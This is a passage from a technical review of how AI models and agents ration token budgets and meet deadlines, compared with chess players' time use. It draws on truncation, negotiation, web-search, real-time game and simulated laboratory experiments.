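Truncated models do surprisingly well on the forecast test, at least when the forecasts stay close to the conditions already measured. Nie and colleagues drew 50 GSM8K problems at random, used Qwen3-8B's results on them to predict its accuracy at several token limits, and repeated this 20 times. The typical error was 3.5 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracies measured at 512 tokens predicted accuracy at 1,024 tokens to within 4.3 points and at 2,048 to within 0.8.

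On MATH-500, the same method underestimated accuracy by about 12 points. At 1,024 tokens, only one chain in 500 had finished, and the model was right on 17.8% of the rest. At 2,048 tokens, 17.8% of chains had finished (the match is a coincidence), so the forecast was 0.178 × 1.00 + 0.822 × 0.178, or about 32%. Actual accuracy was 44%, mainly because unfinished chains were now right twice as often. A longer chain is more likely to contain the answer, even if it hasn't finished.

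A newer model can need a much higher token limit to avoid this decline. With 512 tokens on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9%, but Qwen3.5-9B scored 15.5% and Qwen3.5-27B 18.4%, because their reasoning chains were longer. Nie and colleagues attribute the change to size, but their figures fit a change of generation better, since the 9B and 27B models did about equally badly despite a threefold difference in size. On a smaller sample of 120 problems, Qwen3-32B, four times the size of Qwen3-8B but from the same generation, scored 60%. An operator who had set a 2,048-token limit for Qwen3-8B, where it barely reduced accuracy, would have seen accuracy drop from 93% to 67% after upgrading to Qwen3.5-9B.

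## Whether a system knows how much budget it has left

Chess players can see the clock, so they can hurry through easy positions and save time for hard ones. An AI system can ration its budget this way only if its input shows how much is left.

### How chess players ration their time

In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek and colleagues used 12.5 million Lichess games to test whether players think longest where thinking helps most. For each position, they compared the move Stockfish preferred after looking one ply ahead with the move it preferred after a search of about fifteen plies. The benefit of computation is

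Δ*U* = *U*(deep move) − *U*(shallow move)

where *U* is the chance of winning after each move, as estimated by the deeper search. If the deep move gives a 60% chance and the shallow move 45%, the benefit is 0.15. If both searches choose the same move, it is zero.

In all 11 time controls, players spent longer on positions with a larger benefit. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, they spent an average of 0.67 seconds longer on a move in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games, or about 1.1% of the starting time in both. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit somewhat more closely, but the correlation within a game was weak for everyone, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

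Some of that looseness is unavoidable, because players can't know in advance whether thinking will change their minds. Someone who suspects a trap and spends twenty seconds finding that there isn't one has used the time sensibly, but the measured benefit is zero. When Russek and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, their measure predicted thinking times better.

They also worked out what time costs. From the results of the games, they estimated *V*(*T*, *U*), a player's chance of winning with *T* seconds left in a position worth *U*. Spending *t* seconds to improve the position by Δ*U* is worthwhile as long as

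*V*(*T* − *t*, *U* + Δ*U*) ≥ *V*(*T*, *U*)

A player who followed this rule would move faster as the clock ran down, but real players adjusted less than that. They moved slowest midway through their time, and their pace depended partly on the format, even with the same number of seconds left. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a usual pace for each format and reuse it, which would fit Dziwniel and Lu's finding that players barely speed up until most of their time is gone.

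Language models seem to ration their reasoning less well than chess players do. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), they tend to write too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones. Most do use more tokens on harder problems, but the increase is too small. It is also unclear whether stronger models ration better, as stronger chess players do. Huang and colleagues tested three small models and found that the more capable ones were about as likely as the weakest to keep going after they had found the answer.

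### Interruptible and contract algorithms

Computer scientists distinguish between two kinds of algorithm for working under a time limit, following *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991). An interruptible algorithm, such as a chess engine, has an answer ready whenever someone stops it. A contract algorithm needs its time limit set before it starts, and may have no answer if someone stops it sooner.

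Contract and interruptible algorithms get worse in different ways as time shrinks. Someone with an hour to write a summary might plan to read for thirty minutes and then write for thirty. If they had known from the start that they had only half an hour, they would have read less and written a shorter summary. If they are stopped without warning after half an hour, they have read everything and written nothing. Similarly, a contract algorithm's performance may fall gradually as the budget it is given in advance shrinks, but may fall to zero if it is interrupted, so each case needs its own curve. An interruptible algorithm works in the same order either way, so one curve describes both cases.

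A language model that reasons before answering is more like a contract algorithm, which needs to know its time limit in advance, but the model often isn't told its limit. We would expect interrupting such a system to cause sudden declines like those in the truncation experiments. These declines don't show how well the same model would do if its prompt stated the limit.

Russell and Zilberstein also found a way to build an interruptible system from a contract algorithm, as *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) describes. The system runs the algorithm repeatedly with larger budgets and keeps the last answer it finished. Suppose a model answers a question with 500 tokens, then starts over with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. If someone stops it just before the fourth attempt ends, it has used almost 7,500 tokens, but its best answer comes from the 2,000-token attempt.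 A model that had known the limit could have spent all of those tokens on one attempt, almost 3.75 times as many as went into that answer.

If the doubling continues, this ratio approaches 4 in the worst case. Computer scientists call it the acceleration ratio. *Further Connections Between Contract-Scheduling and Ray-Searching Problems* (2015) defines it as how much faster the processor would have to be to match a system that knew in advance when it would have to stop. So with this schedule, not knowing the limit is at most about as bad as halving the budget twice. On the AI Security Institute's hacking challenges, halving the budget twice lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points.

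### Negotiating against a clock

The clearest evidence that information about time changes a model's results comes from negotiations that Sehgal and colleagues ran. Two agents, one playing a hiring manager and the other a job candidate, had four, five or six minutes to bargain over salary, vacation days and other terms. The software timed each message at a speaking speed of 150 words a minute, and the prompts explained this rule. A five-minute limit allowed about 750 words, and a typical message of 93 words took 37 seconds.

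Two copies of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they knew only the total time, compared with 32% when every message included a countdown. With only the total time, they exchanged 6.7 messages on average. Five messages were enough for them to settle almost every time under a message limit, so they had room to reach a deal but kept bargaining until time ran out.

The countdown mainly made the agents more willing to accept offers. For an offer of the same value and the same deadline, the odds of acceptance were about six times higher with the countdown. The offers the agents made hardly changed.

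Poor timekeeping can't be the whole explanation, though. Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a line in every message that told the agents to act with urgency because the deadline was approaching. It contained no numbers, but it led to more deals than the exact countdown did. GPT-5.1 seems to have needed a prompt to behave differently near a deadline, as well as information about when the deadline was. (The alarm on Lichess similarly adds nothing to what the clock already shows, but players react to it.)

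In a later test, the researchers told agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. The table shows how often they reached a deal.

| What the agents had | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time only | 43.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Total time and an instruction to track it | 55.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| Countdown in every message | 70.3% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

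GPT-5.1 did better when it estimated the time left itself than when it was given a countdown, while estimating did not help GPT-5 mini. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the speaking delay, GPT-5 mini reached a deal at least 95% of the time if it was given only the total time. When it was also instructed to track the time, that rate fell to 21% with a four-minute limit, 52% with five minutes and 60% with six. Since it did better with longer limits, the tracking itself may have used up much of the time.

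Repeating the total time in every message helped GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 slightly and did not help GPT-5 mini. The countdown raised the share of deals in nine of ten model configurations, but only five of the increases were statistically significant. Several models almost never reached a deal under either condition, so their results provide little evidence about timekeeping. The study also had no human negotiators, who might do badly without a watch too.

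### Search agents that stop early

A system that isn't shown how much budget it has left can also use too little of it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hard questions that required searching the web, and set separate limits on how many times it could search and open pages. They also tested it with a budget tracker, which showed how many uses were left after every tool call.

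| Agent | Limit per tool | Searches made | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
| No tracker | 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| No tracker | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

Without the tracker, the agent made about 14 searches whether its limit was 30 or 100. It usually stopped because it judged that it had a good enough answer or was stuck, so lowering the limit from 100 to 30 mostly removed searches it wouldn't have made. The drop in accuracy between the two limits is probably partly noise, since scores varied by about a point between runs.

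With the tracker and 10 uses of each tool, the agent did as well as it did with 100 uses and no tracker. When the limit stayed at 100, the tracker also raised scores by a small but consistent 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points for three models on three sets of questions. These gains may not come from the budget numbers alone, because the tracker also included advice at the start of each run on how to search when the budget was high or low.

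Liu and colleagues then built a fuller system that considered its remaining budget when planning searches and deciding whether to pursue a lead or drop it. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 24.6% with 100 uses of each tool. When the system stopped at the first answer it judged correct, it scored 18.7%, so about half the gain came from using the remaining budget for new attempts.

### Estimating what the rest will cost

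A countdown shows how much budget remains, but to ration it, a system must also estimate how much the task still needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models' estimates on box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. They first recorded each agent doing the task without a limit. They then replayed the run up to each turn, told the model how much it had used, and asked it to give a range for how much more it would need or declare the task impossible.

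A range scored zero if it missed the true remaining cost, *R*. Otherwise, its score was

1 − (width of the range) / *R*

with a minimum of zero. If the true cost was 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scored 0.7, while a range of 500 to 1,500 scored nothing because it was too wide to be useful.

The models that completed the most tasks were not reliably the best at estimating. On the information searches, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76% against 71%), but its ranges contained the true cost less often (23% against 37%). Across all the models and tasks, the correlation between success and the quality of the estimates was about 0.35, so one accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the other. With at most 20 pairs of model and task, a correlation that weak could be due to chance. (The paper also gives the same figure for two different measures of the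 estimates, so it is best taken as approximate.)

On every task, every model underestimated how much budget it still needed more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They mostly changed their predictions only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

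Even these late warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of ending each run at the model's first estimate that the task was impossible. This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But the estimates came from separate replays. In the middle of a task, the models might produce different estimates or continue despite their own warnings.

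Training improved predictions of success much more than estimates of how much budget a run would use. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the box-pushing puzzles. Learning from examples raised its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. The ranges it gave for budget use contained the true amount 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after further training by reinforcement learning. Two other small models learned to predict success with 73% and 79% accuracy on the same puzzles, but their ranges never contained the true amount.

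Reinforcement learning also failed completely without the examples, and the model either declared every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. Trained models kept only 17–36% of their original score when the researchers moved them to a different task. So a model that learns to judge how long puzzles take learns little about how long searches take. Chess players may have a similar limitation if they rely on a usual pace for each format.

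### Signs of hurry

Telling a model that the user is in a hurry makes it write slightly less. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, compared six open models' responses to 2,017 questions with and without an urgent plea for a quick answer. With the plea, the models used on average 10.6% fewer tokens on commonsense questions, 8.4% fewer on grade-school mathematics and 5.5% fewer on graduate-level science. Accuracy hardly changed on the first two sets and rose for five of the six models on the science questions, so the models may have dropped mostly unnecessary text.

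This is a very mild form of hurry compared with that of online chess players, who speed up far more when their time runs low. The models Wang and colleagues tested are now old, and a user's impatience is not the same as a limit.

The same researchers also had four models search for a hidden bomb on an 8-by-8 grid during a countdown. Reasoning left less time to act (in one example, 500 tokens used five seconds). Two of the models, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, reasoned less at each step as the time ran down. Another was brief throughout. The fourth wrote much less after its first step even without a time limit, though the drop was larger with one.

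Models can also cut their reasoning far more sharply when nobody has mentioned time. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models the same problems alone and with irrelevant material, such as a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. The extract cut gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on graduate-level science questions from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy from 78.3% to 57.6%. An unrelated problem earlier in the conversation cut Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning on the same questions by 74%, but its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

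The models mainly skipped checking. With the Shakespeare extract, Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first possible answer to a mathematics problem, but 36% fewer after that. Rodionov and colleagues also deleted the last 64 tokens of its nearly finished reasoning and let it continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. They broke down two models' results on olympiad problems by difficulty, and both models lost the most accuracy on the medium and hard problems.

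An agent that checks its work less and less during a long run could be responding to its shrinking budget or to the growing history in its prompt. Researchers who test budget notices therefore need to compare them with equally long notices about something else.

Cutting off a model's reasoning can itself signal that time is short. The makers of the Qwen3 models supply a stock phrase for ending reasoning early that mentions limited time. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", therefore also tested a cutoff without the phrase, to separate the effect of less reasoning from the effect of being told that time is limited.

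### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

A limit that a model has no information about can't make it hurry. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) note that psychologists make a similar point about people, for whom a time constraint doesn't necessarily create time pressure. The closest chess equivalent of a hidden token cap would be a game in which neither player could see the clock and either might run out of time at any moment. None of the human curves comes from such a game. Dziwniel and Lu's time-blind chess model comes closer because it had no clock readings, but it was imitating people who could see their clocks.

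A language model may also have no way to sense that time is passing. While it waits for a user or a tool, it computes nothing, so a pause of ten seconds and a pause of ten hours look the same unless the next input includes the time. While it is writing, it could in principle estimate the time from

elapsed time = tokens written × seconds per token

Wang and colleagues found that models are fairly good at relating a response's length to the time it took to write. When shown two responses of very different lengths, they identified the one that had taken longer in 67–92% of cases, and nearly always when they also had the token counts. But all the responses in that test supposedly came from one model running at a constant speed. In practice the speed varies, and a model can't infer its speed from its own text.

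A token budget is a poor substitute for a time limit. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), Qwen3-8B made better decisions when it reasoned first, but those replies took at least 12.5 seconds when only about two were left, so they all came too late.

These differences matter much less when the system can track its budget. A search agent with a tracker has a known limit, a running count, and a choice about where to use the rest, roughly as a chess player does. The agent may choose badly, as GPT-5 mini did when it tracked its own time, but human players also ration their time imperfectly. The human curve is therefore a better guide to agents that can track their budgets than to agents with hidden caps, although we still can't take the numbers from it.

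It also matters whether an evaluator tested the agent with its budget hidden or visible. The curves that McFadyen and colleagues measured, for instance, apply most directly to hidden caps. An operator could easily add a running count to the prompt, and the agent might then do better under the same cap than its measured curve suggests. Anyone who relies on a cap to keep an agent's ability below some level should also test the agent with its budget visible.

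## Deadlines in a world that keeps moving

A chess position doesn't change while a player thinks, so a move that takes twenty minutes to find is as good as it was at the start, though the player has less time left on the clock. When an AI system steers a robot or supervises an experiment, the world keeps changing while the model reasons, and an action that was good at the start may no longer be good when the model finds it. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a study of agents in live games, uses the term "action age" for the time between an agent's observation and the action based on it.

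Systems like these need a fallback, a preset action that the software carries out when no valid answer arrives in time. *System1-Arena* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for web agents, coding and text games pause the environment while the model decides, so they don't need a fallback.

### When the best answers arrive late

In *Late but Valuable*, from November 2026, researchers gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, simulated laboratory decisions. The model saw up to five noisy measurements of a sample and had to decide whether to accept it, reject it or keep working on it. The researchers could calculate the exact probability *p* that the sample was good. Accepting was worth 2*p* − 1, and rejecting was worth nothing, apart from a tiny penalty for removing the sample. Accepting a sample with a 90% chance of being good was worth 0.8, and accepting one with a 30% chance was worth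 −0.4.

If time is ignored, Haiku's decisions fell short of the best possible ones by an average of 0.268 when it answered immediately and 0.057 when it thought first. Much of the difference came from cases where the model chose to keep working on a good sample when no time was left. Thinking helped it take the deadline into account. Higher effort settings brought no further detectable gain.

They then removed the option to continue and made rejection the default when an answer was late. For 1,200 new decisions, they recorded each answer and its arrival time, and calculated how much value would have remained under various deadlines. In the table below, the predicted value is the share of answers that arrived on time multiplied by the average value of all answers.

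| Deadline | Thinking answers on time | Predicted value of thinking | Delivered value of thinking | Delivered value without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 100% | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.050 |
| 10 s | 99.7% | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.050 |
| 6 s | 90% | 0.144 | 0.123 | 0.050 |
| 4 s | 70% | 0.113 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| 2.1 s | 45% | 0.073 | 0.023 | 0.049 |

The value fell much faster than the share of answers on time. With four seconds allowed, 70% of the thinking answers arrived on time but accounted for only 29% of the value. With 2.1 seconds allowed, late answers were worth about 0.25 on average and on-time answers about 0.05, so the deadline removed the best answers.

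A short formula gives the error in the prediction. Let *t* be the share of answers on time, and let *v*_on and *v*_late be the average values of punctual and late answers. The average over all answers is *t* × *v*_on + (1 − *t*) × *v*_late. The prediction multiplies this by *t*, but the system really delivers *t* × *v*_on. Subtracting one from the other gives

predicted − delivered = *t*(1 − *t*)(*v*_late − *v*_on)

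(If some answers are invalid, *t* is the punctual share of the valid ones, and the error shrinks in proportion to the share that is valid.)

Suppose the average answer is worth 0.2 and half of the answers arrive on time. The predicted value is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But if the on-time answers are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the system delivers 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The prediction is too high by 0.075, which the formula gives directly as 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30. The prediction is correct if late and on-time answers are worth the same.

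Some of Haiku's error came from combining different kinds of decisions. Predicting separately for groups of similar decisions lowered the prediction at 2.1 seconds from 0.073 to 0.047, still about twice the delivered value. A repeat with 300 new decisions also found that late answers were worth more (0.21 against 0.07), but it did not confirm that thinking delivers less than answering immediately at this deadline.

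When Haiku could choose how much to reason, 96% of the answers it gave within the 2.1-second deadline used no thinking tokens. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens were worth 0.53 on average, but none met the deadline. This doesn't prove that the thinking made them valuable, since the model may have thought longest when more was at stake.

Haiku's slow answers were worth more than its quick ones, unlike slow moves in chess, partly because the study measures an answer's value as its gain over the fallback. A correct rejection gains nothing if the software would have rejected the sample anyway. Only accepting a good sample could produce a gain, and with thinking, Haiku took a median of 4.6 seconds to accept a sample and 2.0 to reject one.

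### Stronger models and busier servers

The researchers detected no deadline effect for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model. Thinking helped it only 0.015 more at 60 seconds than at 2.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sonnet decided nearly as well without thinking as Haiku did with it, so it had less to lose from a deadline. The small-loss view predicts this for a system with good first impressions.

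Harder decisions, though, needed more thinking, so a short deadline, like a small token cap, hurt performance on them first. The same study tested several models on 480 decisions, and two simple rules of thumb both failed on a third of them. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the best action in 88% of this hardest third, while Sonnet without thinking did so in 17%. But Opus took a median of 7.8 seconds on these decisions, compared with 2.8 on the easy ones. Across all 480 decisions, its answers were worth an average of 0.454 with no deadline but 0.047 with a deadline of 2.1 seconds. Sonnet without thinking averaged 0.284 under the same deadline. On the hardest third, no model averaged more than 0.044 of a possible 0.422 in that time.

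Deadlines are harder to meet on a busy server. In one test, Qwen3-8B ran on a single graphics processor with a 45-second deadline. As the load rose from 8 simultaneous requests to 56, the share of its answers in thinking mode that were valid and on time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The server's total output tripled, but it generated each answer at about half the speed.

An answer of *n* tokens arrives on time if

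*n* ≤ *r*(*s* − *t*₀)

where *s* is the deadline, *t*₀ is the wait for the first token, and *r* is the number of tokens per second after that. With 8 requests, the wait averaged about 2 seconds and the speed 35.8 tokens a second, which left room for about 1,540 tokens. With 56, the wait was 10 seconds and the speed 17.4, which left room for about 610. The median answer needed about 1,260. The extra load therefore worked like a lower token cap, and it produced the same kind of cliff as cutting reasoning short. It is as if a chess clock ran faster whenever the tournament hall filled up.

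### Games that do not wait

An answer in the laboratory task keeps its full value until the deadline passes, whereas the situation in a live game can change slightly with every moment of delay.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games in which the agent crosses a busy road, steers a snake towards food, or cooks with a partner. The game advances one step each time the agent generates a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen an action. If it hasn't, the snake or the pedestrian keeps going in the same direction, and the cook stands idle.

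An agent using DeepSeek-R1 with no limit on its reasoning scored 0.92 out of 1 when each game step lasted 32,000 tokens and 0.05 when it lasted 4,000. In one game of Snake, it planned a route from the snake's position several steps earlier and steered the snake into a wall. An agent using DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, scored about the same at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder.

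Running a slow planner and a fast decision-maker side by side worked better than either alone. The decision-maker could read the planner's unfinished reasoning, and the pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the game sped up. Cutting R1's reasoning to fit each step did far worse, usually because R1 produced no action. These models are old now, but the games moved slowly. When Wen and colleagues tried 8,000 tokens a step in real time, each step lasted about six minutes.

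Training can change how an agent's performance declines under time pressure. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained copies of the small model Qwen3-4B on versions of Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. One copy trained in games that paused while it reasoned. Another trained with its reasoning cut off in time for every step. A third trained in games that kept moving, slowly at first and then faster, and saw each change on the board while it was still reasoning. The table shows how often each copy won a Frogger task it had not trained on.

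| Tokens per game step | Trained in waiting games | Trained with reasoning cut to fit | Trained in moving games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49% | 97% | 95% |
| 200 | 8% | 28% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27% | 88% |
| 50 | 0% | 24% | 69% |

When the same model plays the same game, its performance collapses at the first halving after two kinds of training and declines gradually after the third. Between the slowest speed and the fastest, the copy trained on games that wait for the player lost at least 97% of its reward across all the tasks. The copy trained with cut reasoning lost 43% on familiar tasks and 54% on new ones, while the copy trained on games that keep moving lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones.

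The copies also failed in different ways, much as one chess player loses on time and another blunders. At the fastest speed in Frogger, a car always hit the copy trained on waiting games before it finished reasoning. The copy with cut reasoning always moved in time, but 76% of its games ended in a wrong move. Of the games played by the copy trained on moving games, 19% ended in inaction and 12% in a wrong move. Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in simple games and measured time in tokens, so larger agents may not respond to training in the same way.

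Delay can also hurt a model's performance when its reasoning hasn't changed. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models with their thinking modes switched off in a shooting game. The scores below come from the game's single-player level, where the character collects coins while gun turrets fire at it.

| Player | Median response time | Game waits | Game moves every 250 ms | Game moves every 40 ms |
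|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2 s | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Simple rule-based program | almost none | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gemini was by far the best player when the game waited for each move, but it did worse than a simple program when the game kept running. Giving Gemini a memory and several rounds of reasoning per move raised its response time to 5.9 seconds. In the four-player cooperative level, these additions improved its score when the game waited but lowered it at the fastest speed. An agent like this fails the test of direction, since it would play better at that speed with a smaller reasoning budget.

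### Forecasting from answer times

An operator can fairly easily forecast the share of answers that will meet a deadline by recording how long the model takes for each answer and counting those that finish in time, as long as the server is equally busy when the deadline applies. Forecasts based on average speeds are less accurate. Applied to the actual length of each Qwen3-8B answer, the formula above predicts that 75% will be on time with 8 requests, which is close to the real figure. With 56 requests, it predicts 11%, but only 1.4% were on time. The formula's estimate was too high because starting times and speeds varied between answers.

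To forecast the value delivered, the operator also has to know which answers come late. *Late but Valuable* used 600 earlier decisions to forecast Haiku's results on 1,200 new ones. At the 2.1-second deadline, a forecast that multiplied averages put thinking about 0.027 ahead of answering at once, while one that paired each answer's value with its arrival time put thinking 0.011 behind. Thinking was actually 0.025 behind, so only the paired forecast picked the better mode.

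Both forecasts assume that a model would give the same answers at the same speed under a shorter deadline. That was roughly true here. Stating the real deadline in the prompt changed the value that Haiku and Opus delivered by an estimated 0.02 at most, though the margins of error allow for changes of up to about 0.05. Agents that respond more strongly to the time remaining, as some did in the negotiation experiments, would need to be tested at each deadline.

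Answer times alone are not enough to judge a model in a moving world, because actions go out of date at different rates. Wang and colleagues also ran Gemini in a building game and a cooking game. Between the version that waits for the model and the fastest version, Gemini's success rate fell from 45% to 40% in the building game and stayed at 55% in the cooking game. In the shooter's cooperative level, it fell from 70% to 5%.

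Within one game, the decline can be quite regular. Wang and colleagues delayed Qwen3.5-27B's answers by a fixed time, so that only the delay changed.

| Added delay | Median response time | Average score | Steps with a new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 s | 0.33 | 74% |
| 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 0.29 | 49% |
| 1 s | 1.2 s | 0.18 | 20% |
| 3 s | 3.2 s | 0.12 | 8% |

This is probably the clearest evidence that delay alone causes a gradual loss.

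### What happens when no answer comes

A chess player who runs out of time normally loses the game, so almost any legal move is better than none. By contrast, a laboratory that rejects a sample when the answer is late loses at most one good sample. Human errors near the end of the clock therefore reflect a strong incentive to move in time, which an AI system may not have if a late answer does little harm.

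Changing the fallback can change which system looks better, and by how much. *Late but Valuable* rescored Haiku's 1,200 pairs of answers as if the software accepted the sample, rather than rejecting it, whenever an answer was late. With a 2.1-second deadline, this widened thinking's deficit against answering at once from 0.025 to 0.222. Haiku had rejected about four samples in five when thinking, and every late rejection now let the sample through. At four and six seconds, multiplying averages had overstated thinking's advantage when the fallback was rejection, but understated it when the fallback was acceptance.

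In the shooting game, the fallback is to do nothing, and each action lasts a single step. When the game moves every 40 milliseconds, a model that takes 3.2 seconds to respond acts on only about one step in 80, and its character stands still for the rest. Some of Gemini's decline may therefore come from standing still rather than acting on old information. A fallback that repeated the last action might give quite different scores, though it could walk the character into a turret's fire.

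A smarter model doesn't help once a deadline has passed, as *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) points out about a simulated conveyor belt where a default replaced every late decision. A better fallback can help. Haiku's answers without thinking nearly always arrived within 2.1 seconds, so a system could request answers with and without thinking at the same time and use the quick one whenever the other is late. On recorded answers, this raised the value delivered at 2.1 seconds to 0.052, from 0.035 for the better of the two modes alone, but cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. In a live test with 600 new decisions, the gain was similar in size but could have been due to chance.
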